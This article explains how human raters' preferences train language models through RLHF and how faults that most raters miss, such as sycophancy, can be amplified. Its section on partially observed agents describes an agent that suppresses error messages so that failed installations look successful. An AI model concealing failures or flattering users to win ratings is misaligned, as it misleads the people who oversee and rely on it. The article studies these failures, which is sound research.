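# Who rates AI answers, and which faults their ratings miss

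## How human ratings train a model, and who gives them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to give answers that people judge to be good. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first learn to predict the next piece of text from a huge amount of human writing. At that stage, they can continue a sentence in almost any way, including rudely or falsely. To steer a model, developers show people two or more answers to the same request and ask which is better. These people are called raters (companies also use "annotator", "labeler" and "AI trainer"), and the records of their choices are called preference data. The people whose choices go into a dataset are its rater pool. Raters know only some subjects, work under time limits, and have their own tastes. Training doesn't penalize the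 model for a fault that most of them overlook.

### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to get mould off bathroom tiles. Answer A says in three flat sentences to use diluted bleach, open a window, and never mix the bleach with another cleaner. Answer B praises the user for acting early, gives numbered steps, and recommends adding vinegar to the bleach for extra strength. Mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas. A rater who knows this picks A, but one who doesn't may well pick B because it reads better.

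*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides training with human ratings into four steps. First, raters rank the answers. Second, where several people judged the same answers, developers combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. Third, developers use the results to build a reward model, a second neural network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. Fourth, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers need the reward model because this last step requires scores for far more answers than people could read.

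Developers commonly link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that also serves for ranking players in a tournament. If s(A) and s(B) are the two scores, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of A's score minus the other answer's score. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change these chances.

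To train the reward model, developers adjust its scores to fit the raters' recorded choices. For each choice, they use the formula to compute the probability that the current scores gave to the answer the rater picked. They take the negative logarithm of that probability as a measure of error and adjust the network to reduce it. If the rater picked B when B scored one point below A, the formula gave that choice a probability of only 27%, so the adjustment raises B's score and lowers A's. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Their raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

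The record of a choice does not include the reason for it. The rater may have chosen B for its numbered steps, the compliment or the vinegar. The reward model receives only the text and the choice, so over thousands of comparisons it learns to reward whatever tends to appear in winning answers. Lambert points out in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If both answers had recommended vinegar, choosing between them could not have counted against it.

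Then comes optimisation. The language model writes answers to fresh requests, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT this step used about 31,000 customer requests and no human labels at all: the reward model stood in for the raters. Pushed hard enough, such training can turn up answers that the reward model overrates, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

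adjusted reward = score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability at the start)

The number β sets how heavy the penalty is. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, which sounds negligible, but the ratio multiplies over every fragment of text in an answer and can grow very large. The penalty limits how far the model moves. It has no bearing on the direction: a shift towards vinegar costs as much as an equally large shift towards clearer prose. (Some newer methods, direct preference optimisation among them, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model straight from the comparisons. They depend on the raters just as much.)

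### InstructGPT's forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 people for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and set a soft cutoff at 75% agreement, so the people hired tended to share the researchers' judgment from the start. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model follows the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

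The demographic figures for InstructGPT's raters come from a voluntary survey that 19 people answered, fewer than half of the team. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree. 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi (about four people each) and 17% American. Later accounts have treated such figures as more reliable than they are. For example, *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) puts Filipinos and Bangladeshis at half of all OpenAI's crowd workers, but the survey found 44% among its 19 respondents.

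The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, where choosing at random between two answers would give 50%. Agreement was similar in other early OpenAI projects. *WebGPT* (2021), on answering questions with a web browser, reports 73%, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72%. In the summarising project, taking the majority verdict of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the disagreement was noise that more raters could average out. To save money, the InstructGPT project mostly had only one contractor judge each comparison.

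Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their model had merely learned the quirks of individual raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested each model on the group left out. The models predicted those raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices were used in training. A separate set of unscreened contractors also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. These results are decent evidence that the model didn't just learn individual quirks. They are much weaker evidence about faults that the whole pool overlooks, because the new contractors came from the same vendors and could easily have overlooked the same things.

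The instructions also shaped the ratings. While collecting training data, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness.

### Other kinds of pool

Much of a small team's data can come from a few people. *WebGPT* had 56 contractors, and the five most active supplied around half of the data. The project paid by the hour, which gave contractors one less reason to hurry.

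Crowd platforms draw on much larger networks of remote workers. Scale AI launched one of them, Outlier, in 2023. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported in 2025 that Scale AI's customers included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It also found journalists who had turned to Outlier as staff jobs and freelance assignments became scarce.

For harder material, developers hire specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA with over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The science questions went to people with a relevant degree, the programming questions to people with software engineering experience, and the questions in other languages to fluent speakers. A dataset like this combines several different groups of raters. On general questions, 57% of the raters were in the United States and 17% in Britain. On programming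 questions, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

The vendor may also affect the ratings. Scale AI's raters mostly gave firm verdicts, while ratings from a second company, Translated, clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may train raters differently or that the multilingual questions were easier, but their data can't show which explanation is right. They also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists in 2025. Contractors were still doing this sort of work for OpenAI in 2026.

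A job advertisement for an "AI trainer" is weak evidence about preference data, because the job may involve little comparison of answers. Gretel Kahn interviewed four freelance journalists for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. One checked generated videos for Meta, and another corrected transcripts and traced invented facts for xAI's chatbot Grok. They mostly described review and quality control, and little of their work resembled choosing between two answers.

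Some raters are unpaid. On Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors compare the replies of two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Open Assistant, a preference dataset from 2023, relied on volunteers, and Wang and colleagues criticise the limited quality control in datasets of that generation. People also rate the products they use. They can give a reply a thumbs up or down, and ChatGPT occasionally shows them two replies side by side to choose between. Lodoen and Orchard presume that these choices train a later reward model, but Lambert says that some companies train on them while others use them only to compare models.

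Unlike most hired raters, Arena's visitors and a product's users rate answers to requests they wrote themselves, an arrangement called author-coupled rating. They know what they meant to ask. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's requests, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could misread what the writer wanted. But people who rate answers to their own questions may also like being told they are right. Lambert relays a question inspired by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether someone else should do the rating to avoid sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's view even when it is false or unwise.

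### What laboratories disclose

Lambert calls the collection of preference data "one of the most opaque pieces of the pipeline". As of 2026, no open model (one that anyone can download and run) comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. NVIDIA has released the largest recent human datasets for models, and one of them, HelpSteer3-Preference, contains just over 40,000 comparisons. Cost is part of the reason so little is released. Lambert describes a contract of about half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, as small, and expects buyers to discard a good part of the early batches.

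*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. Some of the questions concern raters and other data workers: the main sources of new human-made data, the instructions workers get, where they live, and how the company pays and protects them. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages are not directly comparable because the questions and the set of companies had changed, but several companies had also stopped publishing some information they once published. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

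Some AI companies disclose much more than others about how they build their models. The website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies selling mainly to businesses averaged around five times as many points on this as the other nine, which include the makers of the best-known chatbots. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, xAI and the image company Midjourney share no information about the data behind their models. The non-profit Partnership on AI found in 2026 that model providers had published no research on the risks of worker abuse and labour sourcing. Coyne finds that when technical reports do describe how a company chose its raters and combined their verdicts, the reasons for those choices are often partial or missing. An outsider who finds a fault in a current chatbot can therefore rarely check whether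 the raters missed it, liked it or never saw an example of it.

### Human preferences among other training signals

Current models also learn from signals that need no rater at the moment of scoring. Software can compare a mathematical result with the known answer or run a program against tests. It can also check some instructions about form, such as Lambert's example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. Developers also use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a person or a model uses to mark an answer. They use AI judges too, which are language models that compare answers in place of people. Lambert writes that the proportion of human to AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

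Human preferences are still used where no simpler signal works. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no program can verify. Human judgment also affects the other signals, because someone chooses the tests and writes the rubric, and an AI judge may itself have learned from preference data. For the bathroom question, a rubric written by someone who had never heard of chlorine gas would pass an answer that recommends vinegar.

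### Blind spots

A blind spot is a kind of fault that a rater pool does not penalise on average. It can arise in three ways, and Answer B has an example of each. Most raters may not see the fault, as with the gas. They may see it but not mind, as with B's failure to give a source for any of its advice. Or they may like it, as many people like the compliment at the start.

A pool of raters can have a blind spot on average even if one of them knows better. In HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people rated each pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three verdicts closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This removes careless ratings, but it would also remove the vote of a chemist who was the only one of four raters to vote against the vinegar. They reason, sensibly, that a large disagreement may mean that raters missed something important, but when all the raters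 miss the same thing, they don't disagree about it. The dataset's high agreement score, 0.89 where 1 is perfect, was calculated only from the verdicts left after this filtering.

Whether something is a fault can depend on the raters' role. Coyne separates three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority to decide as representatives of the public. Chlorine gas is a fault under all three. The compliment is harder to classify, because if raters with authority like it, then arguably there is no mistake to correct, but designers who regard flattery as a defect would say the raters got it wrong. Showing that a pool of raters likes a fault therefore requires a standard from outside the pool, and people may dispute that standard.

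A model "learns to hide" a fault, in the sense used here, when training favours outputs whose faults go unpunished. The model doesn't have to intend this. Suppose that early in training, a model's cleaning advice contains faults of every sort. Rude and garbled answers score badly and become rare. Answers that wrongly recommend vinegar don't score any lower for it, because raters miss the mistake. After enough rounds, a larger share of the remaining faults will be ones that raters don't catch, even if the model recommends vinegar no more often than before. It may even recommend vinegar more often, if that advice tends to appear in the friendly, well-organised answers that raters reward.

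Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, which may be an early case of a fault that raters liked. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. They suspected, but did not test, that their instruction to reward humility had led raters to reward hedging, and that the reward model had learned to reward it too. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. They attributed this to the training requests, few of which contained a false premise, and changing the raters would not have filled that gap.

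## Theory: how a shared rating error becomes model behaviour

A calculation with two answers is enough to show how a fault that most raters miss can become more common during training.

### A worked example

Suppose a request has two possible answers: C, which is correct, and W, which is wrong but convincing. In the bathroom example, W is the one with the vinegar. Some raters can spot the error. They still choose W 5% of the time, through slips and haste. The other raters choose W 65% of the time, because it reads better. (None of these numbers comes from an experiment.) If spotters make up 10% of the pool, W's share of the votes is

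0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 65% = 59%

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds of winning. Here the gap is ln(59/41), so the reward model scores W about 0.36 points above C.

The next step is optimisation. Write k for 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting, so that a larger k means stronger optimisation pressure. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the exact solution to this problem: training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(k × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With only two answers, this becomes

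new odds of W = starting odds of W × exp(k × reward gap)

If the starting model gives W 30% of the time and k is 5, the multiplier is exp(5 × 0.36), or about 6.2. This changes the odds of W from 30:70 to about 2.6:1. The trained model therefore gives W 73% of the time, so it usually gets the question wrong, although it usually got it right before training.

| Spotters in the pool | W's share of votes | Reward gap (W minus C) | Trained model gives W |
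|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 0.62 | 90% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.36 | 73% |
| 20% | 53% | 0.12 | 44% |
| 25% | 50% | 0 | 30% |
| 30% | 47% | −0.12 | 19% |
| 50% | 35% | −0.62 | 2% |

The sign flips when spotters make up 25% of the pool. A minority is enough because spotters reject W much more firmly than the other raters favour it. The threshold is higher when the error is more convincing. The pool would need 40% spotters to break even if the other raters chose W 80% of the time, but only about 4% if they chose it 52% of the time.

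Stronger pressure moves the model further in the same direction. With 10% spotters, doubling k to 10 raises W to 94%. The penalty of 0.02 used for InstructGPT corresponds to a k of 50, which in theory would make W almost certain, though a real training run may stop well short of the ideal solution.

The starting model also matters. A model that gave W only 1% of the time would end up at 6% under the same pressure, and one that never gave W would still never give it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this dependence as a bias in its own right. Even if the reward model captured the raters' split perfectly, training would not reproduce that split, because the starting odds still affect the result. In the example with k at 1, the trained model gives W 38% of the time, although raters choose it 59% of the time. If the starting model favours one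 answer 99 to 1, the rarer answer can practically vanish whatever the raters think of it. The researchers saw this in experiments with two small language models.

### Independent noise and shared error

Adding more raters and taking a majority vote makes W more likely to win. If five raters, picked at random from the pool with 10% spotters, vote on the two answers, the chance that at least three choose W is about 67%, up from 59% for a single rater. With 25 raters, the chance that a majority chooses W is about 82%. If the developers train on the five-rater verdicts, the reward gap grows from 0.36 to 0.69, and the trained model gives W 93% of the time.

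In the pool with 30% spotters, majority voting works as intended and lowers W's share from 47% to 44%, because it strengthens whichever side is already ahead.

Statisticians distinguish random error, which varies unpredictably between items, from systematic error, which pushes in a consistent direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that ignoring either can distort an analysis even when raters agree closely. Random error does fairly little harm here. If a fifth of all ratings were coin flips, W's share would move from 59% to about 57% in the 10% pool and from 47% to just under 48% in the 30% pool. Both shares move closer to 50%, but neither crosses it.

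More ratings reduce this kind of uncertainty. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) includes the standard proof that the average of m independent ratings is an unbiased estimate of the pool's preference, with variance proportional to 1/m. For the 10% pool, 100 ratings give a standard error of about five percentage points, and 10,000 ratings reduce it to half a point. But the estimate converges on 59%, so the small chance that C wins by luck with 100 ratings practically disappears with 10,000.

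Real pools of raters contain both kinds of error. In the summarising project mentioned earlier, taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters' mistakes had been independent and all comparisons equally hard, agreement would have reached 81%. Shared errors could explain the shortfall, but so could a mix of easy and hard comparisons, or inconsistency among the researchers.

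Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish a shift in the average vote from correlation between raters. They suppose that distressing work makes raters favour comforting answers. If 20% of ratings come from distressed raters, and distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, its overall share of the votes rises by three points, say from 50% to 53%. This happens even if the raters never influence each other and share no conditions beyond the distress. The rise from 50% to 53% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12, which nearly doubles the odds of the comforting answer when k is 5.

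Correlation among raters reduces how much information each additional rater adds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show this with illustrative numbers. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't make the average more biased, but developers know the average less precisely, so they may find it harder to detect the shift. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect of distress as a hypothesis to test.

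*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compares the two kinds of error in a simulation. It trained a model to predict human ratings from the scores of several judges, then corrupted some of the ratings. With random noise in 30% of them, the model still explained more than half of the variation. With consistent distortions in 50% of them, it explained less than 40%. The comparison is rough because the amounts of corruption differ. Also, one of the distortions was a habit of scoring everything too high or too low, which would cancel out if the same person compared two answers.

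### When training amplifies a fault

Real models can write countless answers to a request, many of them wrong in different ways. Shapira and colleagues worked out the general case. Their subject is sycophancy, but the mathematics holds for any fault that an answer either has or lacks. They proved that

change in the fault's frequency = covariance(fault, weight) / average weight

"Fault" is 1 for an answer that has the fault and 0 for one that doesn't, and an answer's weight is exp(k × reward). The covariance and the average are calculated over the starting model's answers. In the worked example, C has a weight of 1 and W has a weight of 6.2. The covariance is 1.09 and the average weight is 2.55. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives 0.43, which is the increase from 30% to 73%.

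So training makes a fault more common exactly when the starting model's faulty answers carry more weight, on average, than its sound ones. This can happen even if no rater notices the fault, for example when it tends to appear in friendly answers, which raters favour. For a given difference between these two average weights, relative to the overall average, the change in the fault's frequency is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is its starting frequency. The change is therefore largest when the starting model commits the fault half the time, and close to zero when it almost always or almost never does.

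Under gentle optimisation, the condition depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of the faulty answers minus that of the sound ones. Under strong optimisation, a few high-scoring answers can outweigh the rest, because the exponential function inflates high scores so much. Suppose that all sycophantic answers score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so gentle training favours sycophancy. With k at 2, however, every sycophantic answer has a weight of about 7, while the corrections average about 41 because of the few that score 3. Strong training therefore favours correction. In other cases, it can favour the fault, if a few faulty answers score extremely well.

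A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues derived a similar identity for this method, known as best-of-N. The result depends only on how the answers rank, so the size of the gap between their scores has no effect. In the worked example with 10% spotters, picking the best of four answers gives W 76% of the time, and picking the best of 16 gives it more than 99%. These figures would be the same if raters had favoured W by 51% to 49%.

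Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to mixed pairs, in which one answer has the fault and the other doesn't. For each possible mixed pair, they convert the share of raters who choose the faulty answer to log-odds, as with ln(59/41) above. They call the average over all such pairs the mixed-pair bias statistic. If the Bradley–Terry model can describe the raters' choices exactly, this statistic equals the mean reward gap. If it can't, a positive statistic still guarantees a positive gap if it is large enough relative to the reward model's errors. For example, if all the shares lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by two points on average, the statistic has to exceed about 0.22. Without such a margin, the statistic and the gap can have opposite signs, as they do in a four-answer case that Shapira and colleagues construct.

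Averaging log-odds means a few lopsided results can outweigh many narrow ones. Suppose nine in ten sycophantic answers beat corrections 60% of the time, a log-odds of +0.41 each. The tenth grovels so much that it wins only 1% of the time, a log-odds of −4.6. Sycophantic answers win 54% of the comparisons overall, yet their average reward is slightly below that of the corrections, so gentle training would make sycophancy a little rarer. Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal can occur at any overall win rate short of 100%, but at high rates it matters only in theory. In their construction, a win rate of 90% would require some answers that raters chose far less than once in a billion comparisons.

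This doesn't help a small group of spotters, because the lopsided results in the theorem are those on which nearly the whole pool agrees. Even if the spotters in the worked example, who make up 10% of the pool, never chose W, its share would drop only from 59% to 58.5%.

Shapira and colleagues also found positive gaps for sycophancy in public reward models. They conjecture that the gaps are larger when people rate answers to their own requests, and propose a penalty on agreement to offset the gaps.

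### What pooled votes leave out

A spotter's vote looks like any other in the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for information that affects a rating but never reaches the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received or the day of the week. They proved that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer picked at random.

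Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of the customers who rate it come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. For the low-income minority, this information may determine whether they can afford college. The researchers suggest an 80–20 split between the two groups. The other numbers below are made up to complete the example.

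| Answer | Value to high-income users (80%) | Value to low-income users (20%) | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives scholarship tips only | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 80% |
| Explains the Pell Grant | 9 | 10 | 9.2 | 60% |
| Says only to apply early | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 10% |

The answer about the Pell Grant has the highest average value, but the scholarship tips get the highest reward. If low-income users objected to the tips far more strongly, so that the tips' value to them fell from 0 to −100, the tips' average value would drop to −12. Their win rate would stay at 80%, because a comparison records only which answer someone prefers, not how much it matters to them.

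Ignoring how strongly raters feel is sometimes reasonable, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. But it works poorly for errors that only a few raters can recognise, because a chemist's alarm at the vinegar counts for no more than another rater's mild preference for numbered steps.

Hidden context can also be harmless. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value, the reward model still ranks answers by their average value. The ranking can go wrong when some answers are more divisive than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options numbered from 0 to 1, with each option's average value equal to its number. Options below 0.8 have the same value for everyone, while those above are worth double their number to half of the raters and nothing to the rest. Under the Borda formula,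 option 0.9 scores 0.5, below option 0.5's score of 0.6, even though option 0.9 has a much higher average value. The rewards learned in the simulation closely followed the Borda count.

They also tested real data, from a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The training data did not include the instruction behind each choice. They tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak requests, which are written to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher in about 4% of pairs, compared with 25% for one trained on the combined data. This shows hidden context affecting a reward model, but they didn't train a chatbot with it.

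Better algorithms cannot, in general, recover what the votes leave out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly shows that, without information about the raters, a broad class of statistical methods cannot reliably estimate how much different types of rater disagree. The worked example shows why. If each person contributes one anonymous rating, 59% for W could mean that a tenth of the pool can spot the error, or that every rater has a 59% chance of choosing W. Only in the first case does the pool include someone who could explain the error.

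These results treat each person's choice as fixed once the hidden context is known. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) instead assume that people choose with some randomness, and that those who care more choose more consistently. The data then reflect a little of how much people care, but the effect soon levels off because someone who already picks an answer 99% of the time can't pick it much more often. The paper's measure of damage is the best achievable average value divided by the value that the trained model delivers, in the worst possible population. When values run from 0 to 1 and each value difference is multiplied by 5 before it enters the Bradley–Terry formula, no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a ratio below about 2.5. For standard RLHF with no limit on drift, the ratio is at most about 6.4. With such a limit, the worst case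 grows exponentially as people's choices become more consistent.

The exponential case depends on which pairs the raters saw. In a version with three answers, R is worth 1, P is worth 0.2 and Q is worth nothing to 96% of people. To the other 4%, Q is worth 1 and P and R are worth nothing. P is nearly five times as valuable as Q on average, and would win about 70% of direct comparisons between them. Suppose, though, that almost all the comparisons pitted P or Q against R. P beats R 3.7% of the time, while Q beats R 4.6% of the time because of the few people who value it, so Q gets the higher reward. If the starting model hardly ever writes R, and the penalty for drifting from that model keeps R rare, training will choose between P and Q and favour Q. A small minority wins in this example, though it lost in the Pell Grant example. The makeup of the rater pool does not by itself determine which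 answer training favours.

### Raters who see only part of the work

All of the raters discussed so far could see the whole answer. Raters are less likely to see everything a model did when it works as an agent, running commands and reading files before it reports back. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what a model did and fill in the rest with their own beliefs.

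In their first example, an agent installs software and the rater sees a log of the results. The agent can add a short instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log doesn't show the failure, and the rater can't tell whether the agent hid it or never tried to install the software.

Suppose that a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −6 because nobody knows to fix it, and not trying 0. Half of all attempts succeed. Working openly is then worth 3 on average, and suppressing errors is worth 2. But if the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure, the rater values a silent log at −0.6 instead of −6. Suppressing errors then appears to be worth 4.7 on average, so training favours it. In this example, working openly scores higher only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden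 failure above two thirds.

Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" when an agent causes the rater to overestimate its results. Their definition of deception comes from philosophy and doesn't require intent. An expert would be misled as easily as a novice, because the information needed to notice the overestimate isn't in the log.

The second example has the opposite problem. When the installation succeeds, the log is empty unless the agent asks for a long, detailed report, which the user finds annoying. A suspicious rater takes an empty log as a sign that the agent may have skipped the job. If a success with an empty log is worth 10 but the rater sees only a 50% chance that it happened, the rater values it at 5. A success with a long report is worth 8, and the rater values it at 8. The agent learns to ask for the report to impress the rater, even though this lowers the true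 value by 2. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They proved that these two failures cover every case in which the behaviour that looks best to the rater differs from the behaviour that is best. The argument rests on simple bookkeeping:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

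The behaviour that looks best to raters appears more valuable than the truly best behaviour but is actually less valuable. So raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Telling raters to be more suspicious can therefore replace one failure with the other. In small simulations with artificial raters, the agent switched to hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted. The predictions for the second example were right in all but four settings.

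A rater who sees everything an agent did can also misjudge how well it will perform after training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who watches the car drive neatly along the cliff may prefer that route because they assume the trained car will drive equally well. If it doesn't, the preference has trained it to take a road where it can fall off the cliff. In their human study, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. So raters who have read the same optimistic briefing could all make the same mistake.

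Dandekar and colleagues also show that if the rater misjudges the value of a single action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. When γ is 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the original error.

### What the proofs assume

The results on amplification and on partial observation assume unlimited comparison data and a training process that reaches the ideal solution. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training meets neither condition, and that this could change the effects they predict. If training stops early, W might barely change. A training run that exploits the reward model's own mistakes might produce faults that no rater favoured.

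The Borda result assumes that developers pick pairs uniformly at random from all possible answers. In practice a model writes the candidates, so common kinds of answer are often compared with each other and rare ones hardly ever are. The example with P, Q and R shows how much this can matter. Lang and colleagues assume that the same actions always produce the same log, and that there is a single rater whose values and beliefs stay fixed. A person who kept finding broken installations behind silent logs would presumably grow suspicious. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and true value would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from that, though they consider this unrealistic. The bound from Dandekar and colleagues requires raters who never make mistakes and an agent that obeys every preference.

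The assumption that matters most for blind spots is probably that each answer gets its own score. A real reward model is one network that scores the answers to every request, so what it learns from one comparison affects its other scores. If chemists rated other questions about household chemicals, the reward model might learn to mark down dangerous mixtures in general, including the one with vinegar that every rater of the bathroom question missed. But if friendly, well-organised answers won thousands of unrelated comparisons, the reward model might overrate the vinegar answer by more than the people who rated it did.

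## Comparisons of rater groups: background, culture and dialect

In the worked example, some raters spot the error and others don't, and the two groups differ in no other way. Real raters also differ in where they grew up, what they believe and what kind of English they speak. Any of these could affect which faults they penalise, so a pool drawn mostly from one background might miss faults that another pool would catch. Testing this requires ratings linked to information about the raters.

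### Datasets that record the rater

Work on this question began with social media posts, before chatbots became popular. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked Americans how offensive and how racist they found various posts, and what their own beliefs were. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings of chatbot conversations from people of known age, gender and ethnicity. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, which links scores for chatbot answers to detailed profiles of the people who gave them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment, a larger dataset that links choices between answers to such profiles.

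| Dataset | Raters | Material | Countries | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, first study | 641 | 15 posts | US | Score how offensive and how racist a post is |
| Sap and colleagues, second study | 173 | 571 posts | US | The same |
| DICES, smaller set | 104 | 350 conversations | US | Answer 16 questions about safety |
| DICES, larger set | 173 (13 later excluded) | 990 conversations | US, India | Answer 24 questions about safety |
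| PRISM | 1,500 | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | 75 countries of birth | Score answers from 1 to 100 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Choose the best of four answers |

Only PRISM and Community Alignment contain preference data. In the other studies, raters looked for faults in one text at a time. Few preference datasets show who made each choice, as these two do. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness has about 169,000 comparisons from 115 raters but doesn't show which rater made which choice.

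### A conversation that split the raters

In the DICES conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters judged the chatbot's last turn by answering questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. In the smaller set, every rater judged every conversation, so a gap between two groups can't come from seeing different conversations.

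*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and eight were unsure. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters (70%) called it unsafe, compared with nine of the 25 White raters (36%).

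The overall figure of 59% doesn't show this split, and it depends on the mix of raters. If each group's opinions stayed the same, about 43% of a pool that was 80% White and 20% Black would call the reply unsafe, so a majority vote would let it pass. With equal numbers from the two groups, the share would be 53%, and the majority would call the reply unsafe. In both cases, a dataset that kept only the verdict would not show that the groups disagreed.

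The numbers are small, and the researchers picked this conversation from 350 as an illustration. Among that many conversations, chance alone could produce a few gaps this wide. The example shows how averaging can hide a disagreement between groups, but it is weak evidence of what Black and White Americans in general think of such replies.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that pools of raters disagree substantially on individual items, but small leaderboards hide this disagreement. Two pools may disagree about hundreds of answers and still rank three chatbots in the same order if one is clearly the best and another clearly the worst.

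### Beliefs matter more than race for some faults

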